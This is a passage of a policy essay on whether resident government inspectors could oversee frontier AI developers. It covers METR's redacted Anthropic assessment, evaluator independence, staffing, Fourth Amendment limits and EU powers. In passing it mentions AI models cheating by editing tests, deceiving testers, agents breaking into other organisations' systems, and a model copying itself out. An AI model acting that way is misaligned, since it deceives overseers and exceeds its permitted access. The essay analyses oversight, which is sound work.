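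Access mattered to this analysis because METR had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and could date each one by the day it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, which a sceptic could still argue from the released models alone. He notes that including the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

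The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, which was sensible because an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait days for a training run.

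Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly the company's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't see, for instance, the analysis behind its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

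Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the information was commercially sensitive and could help rivals move faster. This is a serious argument, particularly from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but it would also justify hiding almost anything interesting about AI research. The public can't tell whether a given redaction protects everyone or only Anthropic's lead.

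A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the unredacted version and acting on it. METR has no such power. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Secrecy is easier to defend for banks because the officials who read a bank's secrets can order it to change.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the subject. The check would have tested a promise directly, because Amodei had said the pledge was part of a broader push on safety. A bank examiner could demand comparable figures.

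### Which agreement allowed the redactions?

The redactions in METR's report seem to fall under a separate and broader agreement than the October terms, which Anthropic announced three weeks before the report came out. METR had begun work nine weeks before that announcement, and it describes a redaction right for this assessment that covered "any non-public information". Anthropic describes its October terms as allowing only narrow redactions. The assessment is therefore little evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the newer terms.

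| Agreement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts with testers | Models shortly before release, sometimes with chains of thought | Anything it doesn't approve in writing |
| METR's review of four companies, early 2026 | The best internal models, and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Any non-public information it doesn't approve |
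| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, a private risk report and interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Certain sensitive information, through narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | All results on internal-only models; it can also seek redaction of other non-public information |

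The newer agreements don't require the company to approve the whole report. Several also let evaluators say when a redaction affected their conclusions, so readers know where the evidence is limited. Even with both changes, the missing evidence about Anthropic's research might still not have been published, because if the company considers its research methods sensitive, a narrow redaction could remove the same paragraphs as a broad one.

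### The public report and the private one

As part of the assessment, METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

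METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". Anthropic's statement was true if its central estimate was right, but readers would probably have imagined a number well below two and wouldn't have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed two.

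The difference matters because Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

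This correction is modest, but only someone with access to both versions could have made it. It took about three months to reach the public. A similar delay at an airline might mean that an inspector closes a maintenance finding late, but at a company that may be improving its models twice as fast as before, the models in question could be out of date by the time anyone reads the correction.

### Is METR independent enough?

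Within days of Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR couldn't do the job because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Under similar rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

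In the approach to risk assessment it published in October, METR insists on being able to say whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In the Anthropic assessment, it also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR took no money for the assessment, and its conclusions were not flattering to Anthropic.

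Cotra (2026) offers a better defence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though she was writing for herself and not for METR. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge whether they were competent and tough, and a company gains less from hiring friendly evaluators. Publication would also let other companies copy good safety practices, and would bring in scientists who don't profit from faster progress. She thinks these benefits matter more at present than checking companies' claims, because most of their safety claims are too vague to verify.

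By Cotra's standard, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did fairly well. METR described its methods, though it didn't publish its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment did much worse, because the company redacted most of the best evidence. Publication is supposed to make up for METR's social ties, so the redactions weaken both the report and METR's defence against concerns about those ties.

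METR has also published unwelcome findings elsewhere. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents.

Gyges is most convincing about revocable access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, though it criticised them anyway. But an organisation that needs an invitation for its next investigation has a reason to word its current findings cautiously, and outsiders couldn't tell if it had. More disclosure won't remove that reason, but a law that stopped the company from deciding whom to invite could.

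### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". An internal investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

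The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company that lets evaluators in can still reasonably discipline someone who gives them secrets they shouldn't have. But whichever side is right, employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors, published five weeks later, included a protocol for discussions with employees. Clear written permission to answer an evaluator's questions would protect both employees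 and the company's secrets better than leaving each researcher to guess.

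## Could resident inspectors at an AI company know enough and stay independent?

Resident inspectors could learn a lot about an AI company, but they would often struggle to show whether what they had found was dangerous. A government could afford enough inspectors to cover the few frontier developers. Finding skilled people with no ties to the industry would be harder, because nearly everyone qualified has worked for one of about five employers or might want to.

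### What residents would need to see

According to NIST, the US standards agency, its testing centre CAISI already evaluates some AI models before and after release, under voluntary agreements with developers. The administration recently renamed the centre, and the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page directs its evaluators towards demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. These tests show what a model can do but reveal little about how the company built it or uses it, which a resident inspector would also need to know.

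| What residents would need to see | What they could learn from it | What a yearly auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Whether a planned run could teach a model bad habits, or needs tighter security | Changes during the run, and options that managers rejected |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Which jobs a model does before outsiders have tested it, and who monitors it | Models that staff adopted and replaced between audits |
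| Test results | Failed and abandoned tests as well as published ones | Tests that staff repeated until the score improved |
| Incident records | Near misses, and whether repairs lasted | Events that nobody classed as incidents |
| Staff concerns | Disagreements while managers can still change course | Most of them |

Training plans matter because engineers can still change them cheaply. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from choices about how to set up a training run or a training environment, the simulated task in which a model learns by trial and error. If an environment rewards a coding model for passing tests and the model can edit those tests, it may learn to cheat. A resident could ask about this at the planning meeting. An auditor who came months later would find a model that already cheats, after the company had paid to train it.

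Internal use is harder to reconstruct afterwards. Leicht notes that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its first users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally on famous mathematical problems. A company could adopt such a model, let it work on the company's code and replace it, all between two annual audits. The auditor could read the logs if the company had kept them, but could no longer ask the company to use the model more carefully.

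An auditor does better with test results and incident records, since both are written down. But Leicht complains that developers have given outside evaluators only six days to investigate an incident. Outsiders have to spend part of a visit that short learning who runs what, which a resident would already know.

Staff concerns leave the fewest records. An engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy may say so in conversation but never write it down, especially at a company that has just fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. Nuclear workers can take a complaint to an inspector they see every day. AI researchers would presumably also find it easier to confide in an inspector they had known for a year than in a visiting auditor.

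Residents could also check what the company told them. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith, and METR's methods wouldn't have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. A resident could compare an answer with the logs and then ask somebody else the same question, as bank examiners do. After its review of four companies in early 2026, METR called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to an assessor. Without such standards, residents would spend their first months arguing about access.

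AI agents can produce logs faster than people can read them, so residents would have to use AI to search the logs, as METR did when it analysed Anthropic's data with Anthropic's own models. This works for counting how often something happened, but it is a weak check on whether a model is deceptive, because the model summarising the logs may be deceptive too. A rival's model would be a better check, but the company may not want to give it internal logs.

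### Inspecting without agreed limits

If an aircraft has made 3,060 flights since its last landing gear check and the limit is 3,000, an airline inspector doesn't have to work out how dangerous the extra 60 flights were. Engineers assessed that risk when they set the limit, using long records of wear and accidents. Suppose a resident inspector at an AI company learns that a new model deceived its testers in 2% of trials, down from 3% for the previous model. Nobody can say what percentage would be safe, or whether a model that behaves well in trials will behave well in actual use.

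Other industries with resident regulators have at least some agreed measures of risk. Banks calculate Value at Risk, an estimate of how much they could lose over a short period. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the chance that a reactor's core will be damaged in a given year. These figures can be badly wrong, as many banks discovered in 2008, but they give a second person something to check.

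Wills sees this kind of uncertainty as a reason for supervision, since supervisors can develop expertise before a legislature writes detailed rules. Some writers who build on this argument think the case for flexible oversight is stronger in AI than in banking or nuclear power because AI lacks agreed measures. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills also argues that supervisors often use their power effectively even where their accountability is limited.

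Without a standard, nobody can check whether a resident inspector used discretion well. If a resident raises no objection to a training run and nothing goes wrong, the resident may have judged well or been lucky. A captured resident would have raised no objection either. The company also can't prove that a nervous resident was wrong to object.

FAA inspectors relied on Southwest's own analysis when they let the airline's weight errors continue, but they could at least compare the errors with a rule that required accurate weights. A resident inspector at an AI company would often have only the company's analysis.

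Resident inspectors who have no way to measure danger may also end up checking things they can measure, such as whether the company held its safety meetings and filled in its forms. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did something like this even though they had capital and liquidity figures.

Residents need a standard when they decide whether to block a company's plans, because a bad decision could set the company back by months or let a dangerous model go ahead. They can choose which documents to read or whom to interview without one, since a bad choice there mostly wastes time. It would therefore make sense to give residents wide freedom to investigate well before giving them wide freedom to block a company's plans.

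In the meantime, residents could hold a company to its own promises. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works roughly this way. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. The approach has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The promises have to be specific enough to check. A resident can check whether a company ran a particular test before any internal use of a model, but a promise to take safety seriously is too vague. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the questions California still has to settle.

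Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research gave METR a number to compare with the company's private figures, so reviewers can use even a self-imposed limit to expose a misleading statement. But a company that sets its own limit can also change it when it becomes inconvenient.

An agency could also check its residents' judgment by having them write predictions. Before a test, a resident would record the expected result and what result would change his or her mind. After a few dozen predictions, the record would help the agency tell residents with real expertise from those who were only confident. It wouldn't show who was good at foreseeing catastrophes, which are too rare to score.

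### How many people it would take

A team of 15 to 20 people for each developer would be similar in size to the New York Fed's teams for the largest banks in 2014. Five frontier developers would then need 75 to 100 residents.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took roughly half a year of one person's work. A resident team of 15 to 20 could do that much work in less than two weeks. The assessment covered one broad question, so a standing team with similar skills could study many such questions in a year.

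Nobody knows whether a team of 15 to 20 is the right size. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer lines of business and far fewer employees than JPMorgan Chase, so a smaller team might be enough. But AI residents would have to work out which reports to ask for, and would need to understand computer security, biology, model training and office politics. The generalists at Davis-Besse saw the rust on the filters but didn't work out where it came from. An agency could reduce the total number of residents by keeping some specialists at headquarters and sharing them among the teams.

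The Institute for Progress, a think tank, budgets a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee at CAISI, or about $350,000 with benefits and overheads. At that rate, 75 resident inspectors would cost $26 million a year and 100 would cost $35 million, which is $5 million to $7 million for each developer. Companies of this size could easily pay that in fees.

Resident teams would be expensive for the US centre, though. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A temporary loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. The president's 2027 budget request would raise it to $27 million, which would barely cover the smallest version of the resident teams and leave almost nothing for testing models. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year for its existing work alone, and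 residents would add to that cost.

### Who would take the job?

In December 2025 the US centre advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year (NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*). This is good pay for a civil servant, but Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million. At that rate, 75 to 100 residents would cost $75 million to $100 million in salaries alone, about what IFP wants to spend on the whole centre.

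IFP points out that the government can use special hiring authorities to pay senior scientists more than the usual limit. It can also borrow experts, but the main ways of doing so are poorly suited to resident inspection. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in AI experts for a national security crisis. One scheme lets the government share the cost of an expert with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many experts work. For residents, the exclusion is probably a good thing, because they shouldn't be on loan from the industry they inspect. Agencies can hire consultants from private companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Consultants could therefore help a resident team with an unusual problem but couldn't easily fill its vacancies.

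Britain has hired more people. The UK AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, well below what a leading AI company might pay. One of its computer scientists, a Harvard graduate, turned down the chance of a tech job in San Francisco. His team recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

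Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. This suggests that the US centre employs a few dozen people, probably too few to fill 75 resident posts even if they all stopped testing models. Its staff include some highly regarded researchers, but when OpenAI and Anthropic listed weaknesses that outsiders had found in several recent models, they credited several to the UK institute and none to the US centre.

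Wills suggests that governments can attract experts by offering them the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. The US centre can offer public service but little decision-making power, because neither the companies nor other parts of the government have to listen to it. Legal authority might therefore improve recruitment as well as oversight. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has more influence in its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

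Residents would also need to work for a stable agency, because much of their value would come from what they learned about a company over time. The US centre has not been stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November. An AI agency with this much turnover would probably lose track of what its residents had told it.

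### Safeguards in an industry with five employers

Companies can influence inspectors before they arrive. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences American policy, and nine named its control of information. The study predates the current evaluators' agreements, but Ziosi and colleagues still describe frontier companies as holding much of the relevant expertise. If a company designs the safety tests and explains what the scores mean, even an honest resident inspector may ask only the questions the company has already thought of.

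The careers of contributors to *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. One of the writers now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier proposed private governance of AI, now works at OpenAI. Another writer moved into government, at the California Office of Emergency Services. There is no sign that these moves affected the report, but an agency hiring resident inspectors would recruit from the same small group.

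Among the safeguards against capture, rules about what resident inspectors write down should work about as well at an AI company as they do in banking, but rules about where inspectors work next will be harder to apply.

Rotating residents between developers would require few of them to move house, because most frontier developers have offices around San Francisco. But a resident who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would remember which training methods had worked at OpenAI. An FAA inspector who transfers from Southwest to American knows little that American would pay for. If OpenAI knew its residents were going to a competitor next, it would have good reason to tell them as little as possible.

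An agency could reduce this risk by keeping training algorithms off limits unless a resident had a specific reason to see them. It could also bring residents back to headquarters for a year between companies, by which time many of the secrets would be out of date. Because AI companies replace their models so quickly, rotation would waste less technical knowledge than it does at a nuclear plant, where the same pumps may run for decades. It would still be worth staggering the moves, since knowing which managers give straight answers stays useful for longer than knowing a particular model.

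Cooling-off periods are harder to get right. A bank examiner who can't join one bank for a year can apply to many others, but an AI resident who can't join one developer has only about four others to choose from. The resident might go easy on all of them to keep their good opinion, as some patent examiners seem to do with possible future employers. A ban on joining any frontier developer would address this, but at Thomas's figure of $1 million a year, a two-year ban would cost a departing resident about $1.6 million compared with the top government salary, which would deter many good applicants.

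The agency could soften the ban by continuing to pay inspectors while it lasted. This would cost about $200,000 a year per person, which is small compared with the harm from a compromised inspector, but it would replace only a fifth of the pay they were giving up. This arrangement might also attract people who never wanted to work at an AI company, and they may make the best resident inspectors.

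Inspectors can also bring conflicts of interest from earlier jobs. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. An agency that rejected everyone with this kind of background would lose much of the available expertise. It would do better to hire them, keep them away from their former employers for a few years and make them sell any shares in AI companies. Share ownership is one of the few conflicts that an agency can remove completely, although employees of a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell. Burns's removal, which observers attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, shows that politicians may also treat a past employer as proof of loyalty when it suits them.

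Friendships between AI researchers and the people who evaluate them are the hardest to regulate, because the two groups often socialize together outside work. Moving bank examiners into their own offices put some distance between them and the bankers, but an AI evaluator rotated to another company could still see the same people at parties. Leicht admits that evaluators would still have blind spots after rotation, and concludes that the government would have to oversee the overseers, which he calls an open problem.

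Agencies could borrow the accounting rule that bars people with close personal ties to a company from auditing it. They could also include some outsiders on each team, such as accident investigators or former nuclear inspectors. They wouldn't understand every detail of a training run, but they would recognize evasive answers and be less embarrassed to ask basic questions. The US centre recruits for both Washington and San Francisco, so it could also base the specialists who review residents' work across the country from them.

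Horizontal examinations suit AI well because there are only five frontier developers. Each year, one small team could compare how all five monitor their internal models. The comparison would partly make up for the missing standards, since a company that skipped a test the other four ran would have to explain why. It wouldn't reveal a mistake that all five made. Publishing the results would also be delicate, because readers could easily guess which company was which.

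Written dissent should work too, because it doesn't depend on how many employers there are. It may matter more at an AI company than at a bank, because without an agreed limit to compare a decision with, a reviewer has to rely mostly on the reasons behind it.

A second institution would also help, and the UK institute, which has an agreement with the US centre to share research and testing, already partly fills that role. In June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments. Since then, a foreign partner has had the further advantage that the White House can't order it not to publish. The arrangement still relies on the companies' cooperation. The two bodies also recruit from some of the same companies, so British evaluators could easily miss the same problems as the Americans.

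## What legal powers would residents need, and how could those powers be abused?

Residents need a legal right to enter a company and read its records, and the company must face a penalty if it refuses. An airline accepts inspection as a condition of its operating certificate, and a national bank accepts examiners as a condition of its charter, so a company that locked them out would risk losing its permission to operate. No American AI developer holds a licence of this kind. METR's staff work at Anthropic, and Transluce's at OpenAI, because the companies agreed to let them in.

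Congress could require developers to give residents access, but the Fourth Amendment limits how. It bars unreasonable government searches of business premises as well as homes.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a business owner who had refused a federal workplace-safety inspection because the inspector had no warrant, even though a federal law allowed inspections without one. The inspector had come to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, in September 1975 and asked to see the working areas. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had. The agency's selection process had picked his company.

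The warrant the justices required is easy to get. The agency only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. It can also get the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. The justices added that employees remain free to report what they see at work. By that reasoning, an AI researcher could describe a worrying test to a resident who had no right to read the test results. The company might still fire the researcher, unless a statute forbade it.

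Inspectors can search without a warrant in what courts call closely regulated industries. In November 1982, five New York police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart, and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied down identification numbers, discovered that some of the vehicles were stolen, and arrested him. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987) and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Inspecting without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work. The statute must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

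A Los Angeles law on hotels failed to meet these conditions. It required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this requirement 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The majority said the Court had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Needing a licence did not make hotels a fifth, since every business in Los Angeles needs one. The law also gave police too much freedom to choose which hotels to search and how often.

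It isn't clear that frontier AI would count as closely regulated. Being new wouldn't rule it out, since in the junkyard case the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exempt a new industry as hazardous as nuclear power just because its rules were recent. But in the hotel case the majority looked for industries that are inherently dangerous, and noted that people can use practically any business premises for bad ends. An AI developer could say the same about a general-purpose model, though OpenAI would find that argument harder to make now that its agents have attacked Hugging Face. Google, now a frontier developer, filed a brief supporting the hotel owners.

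Lower courts have often let inspectors do more. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, decided after the hotel case, a federal appeals court upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business. The Tenth Circuit (2024), another appeals court, was more cautious about a Kansas dog business that had to open its premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. Companies are also challenging the trend. In a brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks an appeals court to reject a trial judge's broad reading of the exception.

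None of these cases involved an inspector who stays all year. The closest comparison may be Maine's tracking of lobster boats. The state requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that reports the boat's position once a minute whenever it is in the water, even on a private trip, according to Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Amicus Brief*. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by the fisherman Frank Thompson because lobster fishing is closely regulated. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v Wilson*, a brief supporting him, argues that the junkyard decision "authorizes warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). The tracking requirement therefore remains, but the Court's refusal doesn't mean that it agreed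 with the lower court.

Having a resident read a company's internal messages every day is more like using the tracker than like the police search of the junkyard. A careful Congress would therefore write a law that could be upheld even if courts decided that AI wasn't a closely regulated industry.

### What a statute would have to supply

Wills's ban on unsupervised training above a set amount of computing power would put residents in much the same position as airline inspectors, because a company that applied for permission would know what it was accepting. Someone would have to set the threshold and update it as the technology changed. Thomas would give this job to the government supervisor rather than his proposed industry body, because existing companies would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves.

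The statute should also specify which records residents may read, whom they may interview and which systems they may use. A court would look for limits like these if residents can inspect without a warrant. A company's lawyers would probably first challenge a right to "any information relevant to safety", though residents might prefer one that broad.

Congress could handle disputes over records with a procedure the justices described in the hotel case. An official issues an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form that requires no evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner objects, a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, rules before the owner faces any penalty. An officer who suspects the owner will alter the register can guard it until the ruling. The equivalent at an AI company would be a duty to preserve logs and messages, with a copy that staff can't delete.

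This procedure would delay residents when there is a dispute. Disputes should be rare, because most companies wouldn't want to argue over every document with the agency that decides whether they can train their next model. In an emergency, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems, officials could act before going through the procedure, because the Fourth Amendment allows urgent searches.

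These limits might also apply to private evaluators. If they searched a company on the government's orders, a court could treat them as government agents. Leicht's plan would be legally safest if the company had freely agreed to it, but a company that agreed after a call from the White House might later deny that it had done so freely.

Congress would also need to protect employees who talk to residents, and to make the information residents collect exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, as it has done for bank examination reports. It would also have to specify who can stop a company and what evidence they would need. The pending bills give most of that power to officials in Washington, not to anyone stationed inside the company.

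### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has compulsory powers over AI developers but no residents. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models, including through independent experts it appoints. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and they went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).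 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission also questioned the two companies about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems, having found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, but that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The only enforcement reported so far is requests for information. An open letter to the European Council urges EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines follow where necessary, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about themselves, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Residents could help with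 these checks.

### Political pressure

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's best models, blocking foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, which made significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. Claims Journal reports that both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. According to Thomas, informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions. Such a settlement leaves no ruling for the next company to rely on.

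The government did all this without residents, and having them might let it do more. Officials who wanted to punish a company for its managers' politics would have a team inside it that could look for a pretext. Leicht expresses a similar worry in comparing residents to Chinese Communist Party officials inside private firms.

This comparison ignores the officials whom the FAA, the Fed and the NRC have assigned to private companies for decades. Those officials enforce published rules, and a company can challenge them in court. These protections are weaker when the government works informally. Currently, the White House says what it wants and the companies comply, a practice Leicht himself describes as "not precisely constitutional".

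Housing the residents in an independent agency would help less than it once did because, as Thomas points out, the president can now remove the leaders of such agencies at will. He would rely instead on the board of the industry body he proposes. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them.

If the residents work for the government, the best protection against abuse is probably to require written findings. Any order restricting a model would need a document, signed by the responsible resident, that describes the danger and the evidence for it. The company would receive the document at the same time as the officials. In an emergency, the resident could write it within a few days of the order. A determined White House could still use another law, as it did with export controls. But to use the residents, it would have to persuade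 one of them to sign a false statement, which a court could later check against the company's logs.

### Arbitrary decisions

Bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", the danger that a bank would lose customers or money because of bad publicity. Critics said examiners used it to make banks drop law-abiding customers, such as gun dealers and cryptocurrency companies. In March 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop considering it, and the Fed announced the same change in June.

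Reputation risk let bank examiners object to a customer without showing how the customer threatened the bank's finances. Because examiners' work is secret, outsiders can't tell how often they did so. The concept had some basis, since frightened depositors can destroy a bank in days, but examiners can look for that danger in a bank's deposits and cash.

An AI resident would have even more room to act on personal taste, because the field has no agreed measures of danger. "Harmful outputs" could mean instructions for making a nerve agent or political opinions the resident dislikes. Residents should have to tie each objection to a danger listed in the statute or to a specific promise the company has broken.

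The company also needs a quick way to appeal findings, first to someone outside the resident team and then to a court. Some companies won't use it, because they will have to deal with the same residents the following week. Others may use it to get rid of strict residents, as airlines did by complaining about strict FAA inspectors. Whoever hears the appeal should therefore be able to overturn a finding but not to reassign the resident who wrote it.

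### Leaks and theft

Resident teams would learn secrets that rival companies and foreign governments want. A Plebe's Site argues that the federal government is notoriously bad at stopping Chinese cyber espionage, and that some civil servants leak confidential information about businesses they disapprove of.

A team of 15 to 20 residents would only slightly increase the number of people who handle secrets at a large AI company. Keeping a second copy of those secrets on a government server would be a greater danger. Intruders who read OCC officials' emails learned about banks without breaching the banks' own systems. Residents should therefore work only on the company's machines and take away only their findings.

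But a company that controls the machines can see what residents search for and guess what they suspect. United's FAA inspectors worked under similar restrictions, reading safety records while airline staff watched, which made their job harder. Congress could forbid the company to monitor residents' searches and could give residents a locked area for their notes that only the agency can open. None of this would stop a resident from remembering a training method and describing it to a competitor. To prevent that, the agency would have to depend on careful hiring and criminal penalties.

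### A widening remit

Once residents are inside a company, other parts of the government will want to use them. Wills warns that the scope of supervision may expand over time, which would burden companies and distract supervisors from the most serious risks. A team that Congress had sent to check whether models help with biological weapons might soon get questions about children's chatbots or whether a model favours one political party. The European Commission's first requests covered copyright as well as safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Act gives the Commission both jobs, so this wasn't an abuse, but a small resident team with both would have less time for safety.

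The Constitution would do little to stop this. In the junkyard case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that inspectors may come across evidence of other crimes, and that police officers may carry out inspections. Residents who read internal messages could find signs of tax fraud or illegal hiring. If employees expected residents to report such signs, they would write more carefully, and residents would learn less about safety too.

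Congress should give residents a narrow list of dangers they may investigate, and bar them from passing information about anything else to other agencies except to prevent serious violence. But supervision is supposed to deal with dangers that nobody has foreseen, and a list can't include those. The agency could add a new danger by publishing its reasons and inviting comments, or use its emergency powers if the danger couldn't wait.

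### False assurance

People may worry too little about a company once they know it has inspectors. Customers may assume somebody has approved its latest model. Its safety staff may assume the residents would have spoken up if anything were wrong, and legislators may decide that the problem is solved. People near the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could take reassurance from its resident inspectors while acid was corroding the reactor's lid.

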